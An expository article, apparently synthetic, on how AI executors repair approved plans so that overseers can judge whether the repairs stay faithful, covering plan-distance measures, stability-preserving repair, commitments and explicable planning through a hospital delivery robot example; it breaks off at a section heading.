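# Making plan repairs recognizable to overseers as faithful to the approved plan

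## Approved plans, repairs and what an overseer must judge

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a present situation to a goal. Factories, planetary rovers and assistive robots use it. In many of these settings, a person called the overseer reads and accepts the plan before anyone acts on it. The accepted sequence of steps is the approved plan, and the robot, program or AI agent that carries it out is the executor.

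When a plan breaks, the executor changes it, and the overseer has to judge whether the result is still what they accepted. Researchers have proposed several ways to make that judgement easier. The executor can stay close to the old plan, act as the overseer would expect, make the purpose of new steps visible, correct the overseer's understanding of the situation, or explain the change by contrasting it with what it replaces. Much of the evidence for these proposals comes from people judging plans in general, not repairs to a plan they had already approved.

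### What a plan contains

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use a notation that goes back to STRIPS, a robot problem-solver of the early 1970s. A planning model is a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩, where F is a set of facts that can be true or false, A is the set of available actions, I is the initial state, G is the goal and C gives the cost of each action. An action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), which must hold before it can run. Its effects are the facts it makes true, adds(*a*), and the facts it makes false, dels(*a*). Running *a* in a state *s* produces the state (*s* \ dels(*a*)) ∪ adds(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if running them in order from I ends in a state where G holds.

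Take a hospital robot whose overseer has approved five steps:

1. Collect the samples.
2. Drive to the pharmacy.
3. Hand the samples to the pharmacist.
4. Drive to the records office.
5. Log the delivery.

The hand-over has three preconditions: the robot is at the pharmacy, it is carrying the samples, and the pharmacist is there. Afterwards, the samples count as delivered and the robot no longer has them. Logging requires the robot to be at the records office and the samples to be delivered. Suppose the modeller wrote the goal as "samples delivered to the pharmacy, delivery logged", without specifying who receives the samples.

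### How the plan breaks, and what the executor can do

The robot reaches the pharmacy but the pharmacist is absent, so step 3 cannot run. According to *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006), a plan can fail because the world differs from what the planner expected or because the goals change. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), which studies planners that split large tasks into smaller ones, attributes failed preconditions to outside events and the actions of other agents.

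A failed step can break later steps. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026), a single-author preprint from an investment firm, measures the damage by counting the broken action and every later action that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In the robot's five-step plan, two steps are affected, the hand-over and the logging. The drive to the records office is unaffected because it requires only that the robot be at the pharmacy. Tewari treats the count as a worst case, because a substitute action with the same effects would leave the later steps intact. Handing the samples to a nurse is such a substitute if the model records only that they were delivered, but not if it records that the pharmacist has them, in which case the logging step fails too.

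Plan repair changes a broken plan while keeping much of it, whereas replanning builds a new one from scratch. The literature uses these terms loosely. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, call both "replanning", but their definition shows how the two relate. The original problem P = ⟨I, G⟩ consists of an initial state I and goals G. When either changes, the executor faces a new problem P′ = ⟨I′, G′⟩ and needs a plan that solves it while satisfying a set of constraints ψ carried over from the old plan. If ψ is empty, the executor plans from scratch.

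ψ can also require the new plan to resemble the old one, which reduces the work of checking it again. That work might consist of telling other agents what has changed, explaining the change to human supervisors, or running new simulations because the planner's model was incomplete. Alternatively, ψ can hold commitments, conditions that other parties have come to rely on, with a penalty for each one the new plan breaks. "The pharmacist has the samples" could be one. Talamadupula and colleagues found that a planner optimizing for one of these aims is a poor stand-in for a planner optimizing for another.

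Repairing a plan isn't guaranteed to take less computation than making a new one. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, point out that reusing a plan is, in the worst case, among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, though fixing the current plan often works better in practice. They also give a reason for repair that matters directly to overseers: if people have already put considerable effort into validating a plan, a repair that stays close to it spares them some of the effort of validating it again. Language models are greatly reducing the effort of making new plans, and in Tewari's model, once replanning takes no effort, the only reason left to keep a broken plan is that others depend on it, including the humans who approved it. This result is a theorem about a simplified model and isn't backed by data from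 overseers, but it rightly counts human approval as a reason not to change a plan.

### Three repairs and three distances

The robot has three options.

- **Repair A** hands the samples to a duty nurse at the pharmacy.
- **Repair B** leaves them on the pharmacy counter.
- **Repair C** puts them in a ward fridge and returns later. It adds four steps (drive to the ward, store the samples, retrieve them, drive back) and then carries on with the approved hand-over.

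A plan distance measures how much two plans differ. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, define three, each running from 0 for no difference to 1. They looked for plans that were far apart, nearly the opposite of the aim in repair, because they wanted to offer a varied set to a user whose preferences the planner did not know. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, used the same three distances to compare a robot's plan with the plan a human expects of it. For a repair, the approved plan takes the place of the expected one.

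**Action distance** compares the sets of actions in two plans *p* and *p′*:

δ_A(*p*, *p′*) = 1 − |A(*p*) ∩ A(*p′*)| / |A(*p*) ∪ A(*p′*)|

The order of actions doesn't affect the distance, and a repeated action counts once. Repair A shares four actions with the approved plan, out of six that appear in either, so its distance is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33. Repair B's distance is also 0.33. Repair C keeps all five approved actions and adds four, so its distance is 1 − 5/9 = 0.44.

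| Repair | Approved actions dropped | Actions added | Action distance | Hand-over to the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: duty nurse | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | Lost |
| B: counter | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | Lost |
| C: ward fridge | 0 | 4 | 0.44 | Kept |

C's distance depends on treating "drive back" and "drive to the pharmacy" as different actions. They are treated this way because the robot sets off from a different place in each. If both had the same name, C's distance would drop to 1 − 5/8 = 0.38.

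Other counts rank the repairs differently. Fox and colleagues add the number of dropped actions to the number of added actions without normalizing, which gives 2 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. Talamadupula and colleagues also consider counting only the dropped actions, which gives C a score of 0 and makes it the closest of the three instead of the farthest. They link counting both to explanation, since a supervisor may want a reason for every addition and deletion, and counting only dropped actions to communication, since other agents need to hear only about the steps that will no longer happen.

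**Causal-link distance** applies the same ratio to the causal links between actions. A causal link exists when one action makes a fact true and a later action needs that fact. The approved plan has five, not counting links to the initial state and the goal. Collecting the samples makes the hand-over possible. The drive to the pharmacy supports both the hand-over and the second drive, and each of those supports the logging. Replacing the pharmacist with the nurse changes three of the five links, although only one action has changed. A and B therefore score 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. C keeps two of the original links and adds nine, so it scores 1 − 2/14 = 0.86.

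**State-sequence distance** compares the situations the executor passes through, position by position. For plans of *n* and *n′* steps, with *n* ≥ *n′*,

δ_S(*p*, *p′*) = (1/*n*) [ Σ d(*s*ₖ, *s′*ₖ) + *n* − *n′* ],

where the sum runs over the first *n′* states and d is one minus the share of facts that two states have in common. Every state left over in the longer plan counts as a complete mismatch. Repair C has nine steps against five, so it scores at least 4/9 however well the first five states match. Nguyen and colleagues offer a gentler version, in which the shorter plan's executor is assumed to stay in its final state. For A and B the result is odd. If the model records only that the samples were delivered, both repairs pass through the same states as the approved plan, apart from the pharmacist's absence, and their distance is close to zero. The causal-link distance for the same two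 repairs was 0.75.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example of two plans that share no actions, so their action distance is 1, the maximum, but their state-sequence distance is 0.72, or 0.5 under the gentler version. The three measures also require different inputs. Action distance requires only the two plans, state-sequence distance requires a simulator to compute the states, and causal-link distance requires a model of each action's preconditions and effects. If an overseer approved a plan as a plain checklist, action distance may be the only measure available.

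### Three questions that are easy to confuse

**How far does the repair diverge from the approved plan?** The two plans, a model and a formula are enough to answer this, but the answer depends on the formula, as the robot example shows.

**How far does the overseer think it diverges?** This depends on the overseer's mental model, which is their own picture of the situation, the goal and what the executor can do. Someone who watches the robot leave the pharmacy with the samples still on board and head for a ward may think that under C it has abandoned the plan. Someone who reads only the log at the records office may find the same entry after all three repairs. Experiments would have to test whether people's sense of closeness follows any of the formulas.

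**Does the repair keep what the overseer meant to approve?** If it does, it is a faithful repair, whether or not the overseer recognizes it as one. Answering requires knowing which features of the plan mattered to the overseer, and the five steps do not record that. If the overseer cared that the pharmacist personally took custody of the samples, only C is faithful. If any qualified member of staff would do, A is also faithful, and faster. If the samples had to arrive by noon, C might be unfaithful even though it keeps all five approved actions.

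The robot's case shows that the answers can differ. Repairs A and B score the same on action distance and causal-link distance, but very few hospitals would treat a nurse and an unattended counter as equivalent. C is the furthest from the approved plan on both measures, yet it is the only repair that keeps the approved hand-over.

### Where the subject comes from

Plan repair is nearly as old as automated planning. STRIPS had a monitor called PLANEX that detected failures and tried to get the robot back onto its original plan. According to Talamadupula and colleagues, most later work treated replanning as a way to save computing effort and paid little attention to the quality of the new plan. In 2006, Fox and colleagues shifted the emphasis to plan stability, meaning how little a repaired plan differs from the original. They treated stability as a goal in its own right and compared repair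 with replanning on how well each achieved it.

Human-aware planning developed separately, much of it in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced explicability for plans made of discrete tasks, defining it as how well a plan matches what an observer expects the executor to do, given the observer's mental model. Roboticists studying motion had already developed legibility, which is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a robot's goal from its behaviour so far.

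A NASA project combined the two lines of research. *NASA awards technology research grants to address high-priority space program needs* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2016) reported that in December 2016 the agency chose 13 university proposals for early-stage grants of up to $500,000 each. In that year's round, Kambhampati's *Explicable Planning and Replanning for Human-in-the-loop Decision Support* proposed READS, a system for situations such as planning human space missions. It would recommend plans that operators could easily understand, produce "excuses" when no such plan existed, and explain the parts likely to puzzle them. When circumstances or human feedback called for a new plan, it would replan while keeping track of commitments already made to the operators. In a summary chart of the same title, Kambhampati and Zhang class the project as basic research, at the lowest level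 of NASA's technology readiness scale. The Arizona Board of Regents' record of the project lists $500,000 from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and dates from January 2017 to January 2021.

Replanning is harder to find in the experiments. Kulkarni and colleagues had people rate the actions of a simulated self-driving car and a delivery robot. The raters judged complete plans that they had not approved beforehand, and no plan failed partway through.

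## First view: keep the repair close to the approved plan

The argument for staying close to the approved plan is that the overseer has already checked it. If the executor changes one step out of thirty, the overseer can check that step and whatever depends on it, and rely on the earlier approval for the rest. The overseer would have to check a new plan from the start, often with less time because the work is already under way.

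*A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, which Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues wrote before their work on replanning metrics, illustrates the argument with planetary rovers. When a rover's plan changes, the new one has to satisfy mission controllers on Earth and pass mechanical and electrical checks on board. The paper calls the effort of comparing the new plan with the old one "reverification complexity". This effort is computational for a machine and cognitive for a person.

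The argument depends on how the overseer approved the plan. An overseer who checked each step separately can reuse most of those checks after a small repair. But one who approved the plan because it fitted a budget or a deadline has to review the whole plan again, even if few steps have changed, since one slow step can make the whole plan late.

### Repair by local search

Fox and colleagues built their repair method on LPG, a planner that works by local search. LPG keeps a complete candidate plan that may contain flaws, such as an action whose preconditions are not met, and it adds and removes actions until no flaws remain. A fresh planning run starts with an almost empty candidate, but repair starts with the approved plan, most of which still works, so the search can finish with a plan close to it. A designer can also make the search favour similar plans by including similarity to the approved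 plan in the score that ranks candidates.

The hospital robot's search would begin with the approved steps, which have one flaw because the hand-over requires the pharmacist, who is absent. If the model includes an action that brings the pharmacist back, the planner can add it. The planner can instead remove the hand-over, but this creates a new flaw because the logging step requires the samples to be delivered. Adding "hand the samples to the nurse" fixes that flaw, and the search stops with one step replaced.

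Fox and colleagues found that this repair method produced more stable plans than replanning from scratch, and did so faster. They borrowed the word "stability" from control theory, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*. Tewari cites their figures for DriverLog-Time, a test domain in which drivers and trucks deliver packages and actions take time. Repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions in that domain, while replanning changed 66.0%. Fox and colleagues also reported that as little as 15–20% of the original plan can survive replanning, and that repair's advantage grew with problem size.

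The replanner in this comparison had no access to the old plan and no reason to produce a similar one, so its 66.0% shows how far a new plan drifts when the planner isn't trying to preserve the old one. Some of that drift is probably arbitrary. In a delivery domain, two trucks may do a job equally well, and a planner that ignores the old plan may swap them for no reason an overseer would recognize. Avoiding such pointless changes is perhaps the least controversial benefit of stability.

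### Finding the closest possible plan

LPG's repairs tend to be close to the old plan, but they are not guaranteed to be the closest available. Saetti and Scala's method, RESA ("repair for stability"), provides that guarantee. They translate the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem with altered costs instead of writing a new repair algorithm. The lowest-cost plan for the translated problem is the closest repair. They use the same distance as Fox and colleagues, the number of dropped actions plus the number of added ones, counting repetitions.

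The translated problem gives the planner four kinds of action:

- For each step of the old plan, a copy that costs 0. Running it ticks that step off.
- Actions that do not appear in the old plan, which cost 1 each.
- Extra repetitions of actions from the old plan, beyond the number it contained, which also cost 1 each.
- For each step of the old plan, a dummy action that ticks the step off without carrying it out. This costs 1.

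A "switch" action ends the part of the plan that the executor will carry out, and only the dummy actions can run after it. The goal is the original goal plus the requirement that every old step be either reused or given up. The switch and each reused step add 0 to the plan's total, while each step given up and each new step add 1, so the total is exactly the distance between the two plans. Saetti and Scala prove that the translated problem has a solution whenever the original does, that its optimal solution is the closest repair, and that the translated problem grows only linearly with the size of the repair problem.

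The hospital robot's repairs therefore cost the same as under Fox and colleagues' count. The nurse and counter repairs cost 2 each, and the ward fridge repair costs 4 if the model allows the pharmacist to return. The nurse repair costs 1 for the new action and 1 for giving up the approved hand-over, while reusing the remaining steps adds nothing. An optimal planner could choose either the nurse or the counter. The translation also discards the original action costs, so a long drive adds no more to the total than a short one.

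Saetti and Scala tested the method on 666 repair problems, which they made by taking problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition and running one, two or five random actions from each starting state. Planners that guarantee an optimal solution attempted 318 of them. A standard search algorithm with a simple heuristic solved 234 through RESA but only 125 from scratch, apparently because the free actions steer the search along the old plan. Delfi1, the competition's winning planner, did slightly worse through RESA, solving 229 problems compared with 243 from scratch. Saetti and Scala suspect that its preprocessing handles the translated problems poorly. The gains also shrank as the disturbance grew. The simple search solved 85 of 106 problems after one random action and 72 after five.

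The optimal repairs were much closer to the old plans. In a domain about moving data through a network, Delfi1's repairs differed from the old plan by 1.8 actions on average, and its fresh plans by 8.9. In a domain based on the board game Agricola, the LPG-based repair system averaged a distance of 126.5, compared with 14.5 for RESA with Delfi1, so a repair system designed for stability can still make many unnecessary changes. The advantage depends on the planner finding an optimal solution. LAMA is a faster planner that returns any reasonable solution. In Termes, a domain with very long plans, its repairs with RESA had an average distance of 1,160, compared with 605 for its fresh plans.

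### What preservation costs in travel planning

Travel planning raises this question when a flight is cancelled after the traveller has accepted an itinerary. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of revising itineraries. The full replanner uses a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver, Z3, to build a new itinerary, with no preference for keeping the old one. IPyHOPPER, a hierarchical repair program that uses no language model, reconstructs the breakdown of the trip into tasks and subtasks. It replaces the smallest task that contains the failure and moves to a larger task if that doesn't work. The local editor, adapted from a system called iTIMO, has a language model add, replace or delete items in the itinerary within a limited number of rounds.

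The researchers tested the methods on 500 cases with a single disruption, of which 125 had no valid solution, and on 200 solvable cases with several disruptions at once. A revision counted as a success only if it satisfied the traveller's original requirements. In the unsolvable cases, the correct answer was to report that no itinerary would work. To measure stability, they divided each itinerary into "slots", such as the hotel in a given city or the flight on a given route, and counted how many kept their original contents.

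| Method | Success, one disruption | Edits | Slots kept | Success, several disruptions | Edits | Slots kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |

The figures for replanning and local editing come from runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash. With two other language models, success on single disruptions fell as low as 84.6% for replanning and 67.0% for local editing. The averages for edits and slots kept include only successful repairs.

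With single disruptions, staying close to the original plan barely reduced the number of successes. Replanning succeeded in 485 cases and hierarchical repair in 484, and Yuan and colleagues rightly decline to rank the methods on that difference. With several disruptions, replanning succeeded in eight more cases out of 200, and 12 of hierarchical repair's attempts reached its 300-second limit. Both methods succeeded in 167 of these harder cases, where replanning averaged 9.1 edits and hierarchical repair averaged 2.2. Most of the changes made by replanning were therefore unnecessary for a valid itinerary, but a traveller would still have had to review them.

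Insisting on small changes can make repair less likely to succeed. When a flight, a hotel and an attraction all became unavailable, the local editor using Gemini repaired 19 of 50 itineraries, compared with 41 for hierarchical repair and 46 for replanning. Yuan and colleagues caution that the methods also had different time and correction budgets and could consider different options, so the gap can't be attributed to local editing alone. Although it made few edits, the editor used roughly 20,000 tokens per single-disruption case, while the replanner used about 1,000.

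No travellers took part in the study. The accepted itineraries came from a benchmark, and the researchers compared slots automatically, counting each one equally whether it held the flight home or an afternoon at a museum. The study shows that a repair program can usually restore a valid trip with few changes. It has no data on whether travellers would check those changes faster or recognize the result as the trip they had accepted.

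### Putting a price on each change

If stability is worth something, an executor should sometimes accept a worse plan in order to keep it. Tewari's theoretical preprint, dated November 2026, gives a formula for when. Suppose a disruption affects a share *d* of a plan with *n* actions. The best fresh plan is worth V. Repair loses some quality, Δ(*d*), and costs c_R(*d*) to compute, while replanning costs c_P. Each unit of plan distance has a price σ, which stands for everything that changing the plan costs other people, including the overseer who has to approve it again. The values of the two options are:

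U_repair = V − Δ(*d*) − c_R(*d*) − σ·*n*·δ_R(*d*)

U_replan = V − c_P − σ·*n*·δ_P

Here δ_R(*d*) and δ_P are the distances that repair and replanning introduce, per action in the plan. Setting the two values equal gives the price at which repair becomes the better choice, in cases where replanning would otherwise win:

σ* = [Δ(*d*) + c_R(*d*) − c_P] / (*n*·[δ_P − δ_R(*d*)])

Tewari's baseline has 30 actions, V = 40, c_P = 3, δ_P = 0.8, c_R(*d*) = 6*d*^1.2, Δ(*d*) = 8*d*^1.5 and δ_R(*d*) = 0.25*d*. If the disruption affects half the plan (*d* = 0.5), repair loses 2.83 to lower quality and 2.61 to computation, leaving 34.56. Replanning leaves 37, so it is better by 2.44 when there is no penalty for changing the plan.

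Repair moves the plan by 3.75 units of distance, and replanning moves it by 24. Before any penalty for distance, the replanned plan is worth 2.44 more than the repaired one, so the two are equal at a penalty of σ* = 2.44 / (24 − 3.75) ≈ 0.12 per unit. At any higher penalty, the executor should keep the repaired plan. At σ = 0.25, for instance, repair is worth 33.62 and replanning 31.

Now suppose replanning takes no compute, which is nearly true for some language models. The threshold rises to 5.44 / 20.25 ≈ 0.27, so with the penalty still at 0.25, replanning scores higher, 34 to 33.62. A penalty that once protected the approved plan may not protect it when planning takes less compute, so whoever sets the penalty has to revisit it.

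Tewari chose illustrative numbers to draw the figures and did not fit them to data. He cites the results of Fox and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues as qualitative support, since in both studies repair changed the plan much less than replanning did. A designer assigns the penalty for each changed step. Nobody has measured how much a changed step burdens an overseer, and a small error in the penalty can reverse the model's recommendation.

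One of Tewari's remarks limits the argument for stability. He considers a review that takes a fixed amount of work after any change, plus more for each changed action. The fixed amount is the same for repair and replanning, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If an organization requires a full review after any change, a small repair saves its reviewers no work. The validation argument holds only where reviewers are able and allowed to check just the differences between the two plans.

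The model also measures each change from the plan currently in force. It therefore penalizes each repair only for its own few changes, even if a series of small repairs has carried the plan far from the one the overseer first approved. Tewari includes a penalty for accumulated repairs, which he calls patch debt, but this represents the growing awkwardness of adapting a plan that has already been patched, not the plan's distance from the one first approved.

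### Does any of this rest on human data?

One claim about people recurs in this literature: that stable plans reduce the cognitive load on human observers.

Saetti and Scala make the claim and cite Fox and colleagues for it. In their abstract, Fox and colleagues say they "present arguments" that stability is valuable, and the results they report there are about how stable the plans are and how efficiently they are produced. Tewari, who builds on their work, calls their case for stability informal. In *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, Talamadupula and colleagues divide the benefits Fox and colleagues list into measurable ones, such as planning time and plan quality, and "intangibles", which include the cognitive load on observers.

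The claim rests on arguments, and this line of work has no measurements of people to support it. Saetti and Scala counted actions, Yuan and colleagues counted slots, and Tewari assigned a penalty. The claim is plausible, because a person who remembers a plan should find it easier to check one changed step than twenty. But the effect could be small if the overseer has forgotten the plan, or if the changed step is the only difficult one.

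A suitable experiment would have people approve a plan, show them repairs that differ from it by varying amounts, and record how long they take to check each repair and how many faults they miss. Ratings of how different two plans seem would not be enough, because a repair can seem very similar to the approved plan and still take a long time to verify.

### Should the executor keep the steps or the commitments?

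A group at Arizona State University and NASA Ames Research Center has raised the more basic objection that a new plan should preserve what other people rely on, and that keeping the same steps is an unreliable way to do that. William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati made the argument in 2005, and later work with Kartik Talamadupula and David Smith developed it.

In their travel example, a traveller is flying from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas, and tells a friend who lives there. The friend arranges to meet the traveller at the airport. Then a cheaper fare appears. The traveller may also have a non-refundable ticket and a deadline in Los Angeles, and any new plan should take account of both. As far as the friend is concerned, though, the traveller is committed only to the meeting. A new plan that changes every flight but still passes through Las Vegas at the right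 time would suit the friend better than one that keeps most of the old plan but skips the stopover.

The group has three models of replanning, one for each kind of constraint ψ that an old plan can impose: none, similarity or commitments. Each fits a different situation for a planetary rover:

- Replanning as restart: when a rover finds a rock in its path and has to react at once, a new route is better than an attempt to salvage the old one.
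- Replanning to reduce verification cost: a new plan that resembles the old one leaves controllers and on-board checks less to compare.
- Replanning to respect commitments: if the rover Spirit relies on the rover Opportunity to send its experimental results back to base, Opportunity's new plan should still include the transmission.

To compare the three models fairly, the group gave them all to the same planner, using soft goals, which the planner may leave unachieved but is penalized for missing. To encourage similarity, they added one soft goal for each step in the old plan, achieved when the new plan carries out that step. To protect commitments, they added one for each fact that others rely on, achieved when the new plan makes that fact true. With neither set of goals, the planner plans from scratch.

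In *The Metrics Matter!*, Talamadupula and colleagues tried this in a simulated warehouse where forklifts and transports carry packages from shelves to packing stations. Packages could fall off, and vehicles could break down and need a tow truck. The test covered 48 problems, each with one to twelve packages. The four kinds of commitment were a forklift holding a package, a package on a transport, a tow truck towing a vehicle, and a package delivered to a packer. Each broken commitment carried the same penalty.

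Each planner did best on the measure it was optimizing. Planning from scratch was faster by orders of magnitude, and the planner that aimed for similarity stayed closest to the old plan. But the similarity planner also generally broke the most commitments, even more than the planner that ignored the old plan. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest that the steps it had to change may have been the ones that created the commitments, and that some of the steps it kept may no longer have had the same results because the world had changed.

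This is the strongest evidence against using similarity as a substitute for commitments, though it comes from one invented domain and one planner. The test also treated every fact of the four kinds that the old plan produced as a commitment, whether or not another agent needed it. A real overseer probably cares about fewer facts, and about some far more than others. The similarity planner penalized only dropping old steps, so it could add new ones freely. RESA penalizes both and might have behaved differently.

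### What a defender of stability can reply

The commitment approach requires someone to list the commitments. In the warehouse, the researchers had written the list themselves. The hospital robot's overseer approved five steps but never said whether the pharmacist in particular had to take the samples. Without a list, the executor can still compare steps, and keeping a step often preserves the unstated fact that made it matter. The warehouse result shows that this can fail badly, but inferring an overseer's commitments from a checklist could fail too, and nobody has compared the two methods.

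Staying close to the approved plan also makes a repair easier to check. A new plan that keeps every listed commitment may still contain twenty unfamiliar steps, and the overseer has to examine them because any one could be unsafe or too expensive. The critics accept this. One of their three models aims to make verification easier, and *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* treats similarity as a further kind of commitment, to the structure of the old plan. Tewari also penalizes distance from the old plan as a proxy for the needs of overseers and other agents, and he cites Cushing and Kambhampati for the view that the usual reasons for preserving a plan come down to the presence of others. He and the critics disagree mostly about whether counting changed steps is a good enough proxy for those needs.

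Since both aims can be written as soft goals, an executor can pursue them together. Suppose the hospital robot gets a penalty of 1 for each step it drops or adds, and a penalty of *k* if the pharmacist does not end up with the samples. The nurse and counter repairs each have a total penalty of 2 + *k*, and the ward fridge repair has a total of 4, so the fridge is the best repair when *k* is more than 2. Counting steps cannot separate the nurse from the counter, but a further penalty for leaving samples with no member of staff would. The overseer has to set these penalties, ideally when they approve the plan.

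## Second view: do what the overseer would expect

The second approach aims for explicability, a close match between the repair and what the overseer expects the executor to do. The number of changed steps doesn't measure this, because a repair that changes one step can startle an overseer while one that changes ten may look normal.

### Scoring a plan against expectations

For a planner to use a mental model, someone has to write it as a second planning model, with its own facts, actions, starting state, goal and costs. Any of these can differ from the executor's. The overseer may credit a robot with an ability it lacks, for instance, or may not know that a corridor is closed. Sreedharan and colleagues take the set of plans the overseer expects, Π_H, and score a plan π by its distance to the nearest of them:

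E(π) = f( −min D(π, π′) ), with the minimum taken over all π′ in Π_H

Here D is a plan distance and f is any increasing function. A plan that matches one expected plan exactly gets the top score, however much it differs from the other expected plans.

Most of this research assumes that people expect the most efficient valid plans in their own mental model. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that work in this area tends to treat people as perfectly rational. An overseer might instead expect whatever the hospital usually does, even if they could think of a shorter plan.

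The most expected plan may be expensive, so explicable planning trades the score against cost. Among the plans that work in the executor's own model, it picks the one that minimizes

C(π) + α · min D(π, π′)

where C(π) is the plan's cost to the executor and the designer sets the weight α. At α = 0 the executor takes the cheapest plan, and as α grows it accepts more cost to meet expectations. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, state the idea as two conditions. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and in the human's model the plan must cost about as much as the best plan there.

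### Two reference points for a repair

Researchers defined explicability for plans made from scratch. Applying it to a repair raises the question of which expectations count, because the overseer expects the approved plan until they hear of the disruption and then expects some fix.

Suppose that in the hospital robot's overseer's first mental model, the pharmacist is at the pharmacy and only a pharmacist may accept samples. The approved plan is the one with the fewest steps. Then the overseer learns that the pharmacist is out for an hour. Their second mental model differs only in that fact, and they also know that the samples must stay cold in the meantime. The shortest plan they can think of is now the trip to the ward fridge, repair C.

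| Repair | Steps | Action distance to the approved plan (before the news) | Action distance to the expected fix (after the news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: duty nurse | 5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| B: counter | 5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| C: ward fridge | 9 | 0.44 | 0 |

If the executor measures distance from the approved plan, C is both longer and further away than the nurse repair, so no value of α would make the executor choose it. Explicability is then the same as plan stability. If the executor measures distance from the expected fix instead, it prefers C when α exceeds 4/0.6, or about 6.7, because C's smaller distance then outweighs its four extra steps.

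A different distance measure can change this result. Chakraborti and colleagues' second condition compares plans by their cost in the human's model instead of by their lists of actions. In the overseer's first mental model, C is four steps longer than necessary, but A and B are worse because they fail. A nurse or a counter can't accept samples in that model. By this measure, C is the closest repair at both reference points.

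The right reference point depends on what the overseer knows when judging the repair. In Chakraborti and colleagues' main example, a robot searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander outside, whose map predates the disaster. The robot may have good reason not to report every blocked corridor, since the commander is busy running the whole operation. The commander will then keep expecting routes based on the old map.

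An overseer's expectations can also change without a report. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) replaces the fixed mental model with a probability distribution over possible models. The planner assumes that a person updates this distribution while watching the robot. An overseer who sees the hospital robot turn away from an empty pharmacy may work out that the pharmacist is missing and expect a fix before anyone tells them.

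### Learning which steps make sense to people

The formulas need a mental model, but people's mental models are hidden. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) avoids writing one down. It assumes that people make sense of a plan by linking its actions to tasks, such as "picking up the cup". An action is inexplicable if a person can't link it to any task, and a plan's explicability is the share of its actions that a person can link to at least one.

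Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rover that has to fill a storage area and observe two locations. An observer can label its actions COLLECT, STORE or OBSERVE. The rover drives towards a resource and loads it, and the observer labels both actions COLLECT and expects STORE next. The rover then drives somewhere else, which is unexpected, but the observer can still explain it as a trip to an observation point and labels it OBSERVE. When the rover drives straight back, the observer can't explain the action and leaves it unlabelled. They also score predictability, which is roughly how often the observer correctly guesses the next task.

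A conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences, learns from labelled plans how people assign these tasks. The model can use the action, the state of the world after it, how the robot moves, and how close the robot is to people. The planner can score a set of candidate plans with the model and pick the best one, or use the predicted scores to guide its search.

The first test was a simulation on a four-by-four grid. The rover had a public goal, which the observer knew, and some hidden goals. These were extra places it had to visit, which made it wander. A program labeled the rover's actions, marking one inexplicable if it brought the rover no closer to its public goal or if its purpose was ambiguous.

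After training on 1,000 plans, the model's predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones, even when the rover had up to six hidden goals instead of the three or fewer used in training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method works whether the two models are similar or very different, which is generous given that the predictions can be off by half. Still, when the predictions were used to choose among 20 candidate plans, the chosen plans were significantly more explicable than random ones, except when the rover had at most one hidden goal.

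Zhang and colleagues then built the learned scores into a standard planner, FF, and compared it with ordinary FF on problems where FF's plans were likely to look odd. The modified planner's plans were significantly more explicable in every trial. Plans from the version that aimed at predictability averaged 23.4 to 26.3 steps across six trials, against 21.9 to 24.1 for ordinary FF, and the increase within a trial ranged from almost nothing to 12%.

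The second test used people and a physical robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks took the robot more effort to lift because they were heavy, but people couldn't tell them apart from the light ones. To build a tower of three, the robot's lowest-effort plan might be to leave a heavy block in place and stack two light ones on it, even if this took more actions than an observer would think necessary. For training, the researchers wrote and labelled plans for 23 problems by hand, then swapped the names of the blocks to produce about 15,000 examples.

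Thirteen people recruited on campus watched videos of the robot solving eight new problems, once with the optimal plan and once with the explicable one. They labelled each action and then rated from 1 to 10 how comprehensible each plan was.

| | Cheapest plan | Explicable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Actions people could explain | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Average rating (1–10) | 6.92 | 9.65 |

Both differences were significant (p < 0.001), and the ratings broadly agreed with the labels. But the researchers chose test problems where the robot's plans were likely to look strange, so an overseer would gain less on ordinary tasks. The participants also had not approved a plan beforehand, and no plan broke partway through.

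The study also used a single task label, "building tower", so participants only had to decide whether each action helped to build the tower, not whether it was a reasonable way to build it. Zhang and colleagues open their paper with a robot that darkens a room by breaking the light bulbs. An observer could easily link that action to the task of darkening the room, so it would be perfectly explicable under a score that counts labelled actions. The hospital robot's overseer could likewise label both the nurse and the counter repairs "deliver the samples", and each would score 5 out of 5. The ward fridge repair would score 5 out of 9 if the overseer couldn't see the point of the detour.

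### When nobody can write the mental model down

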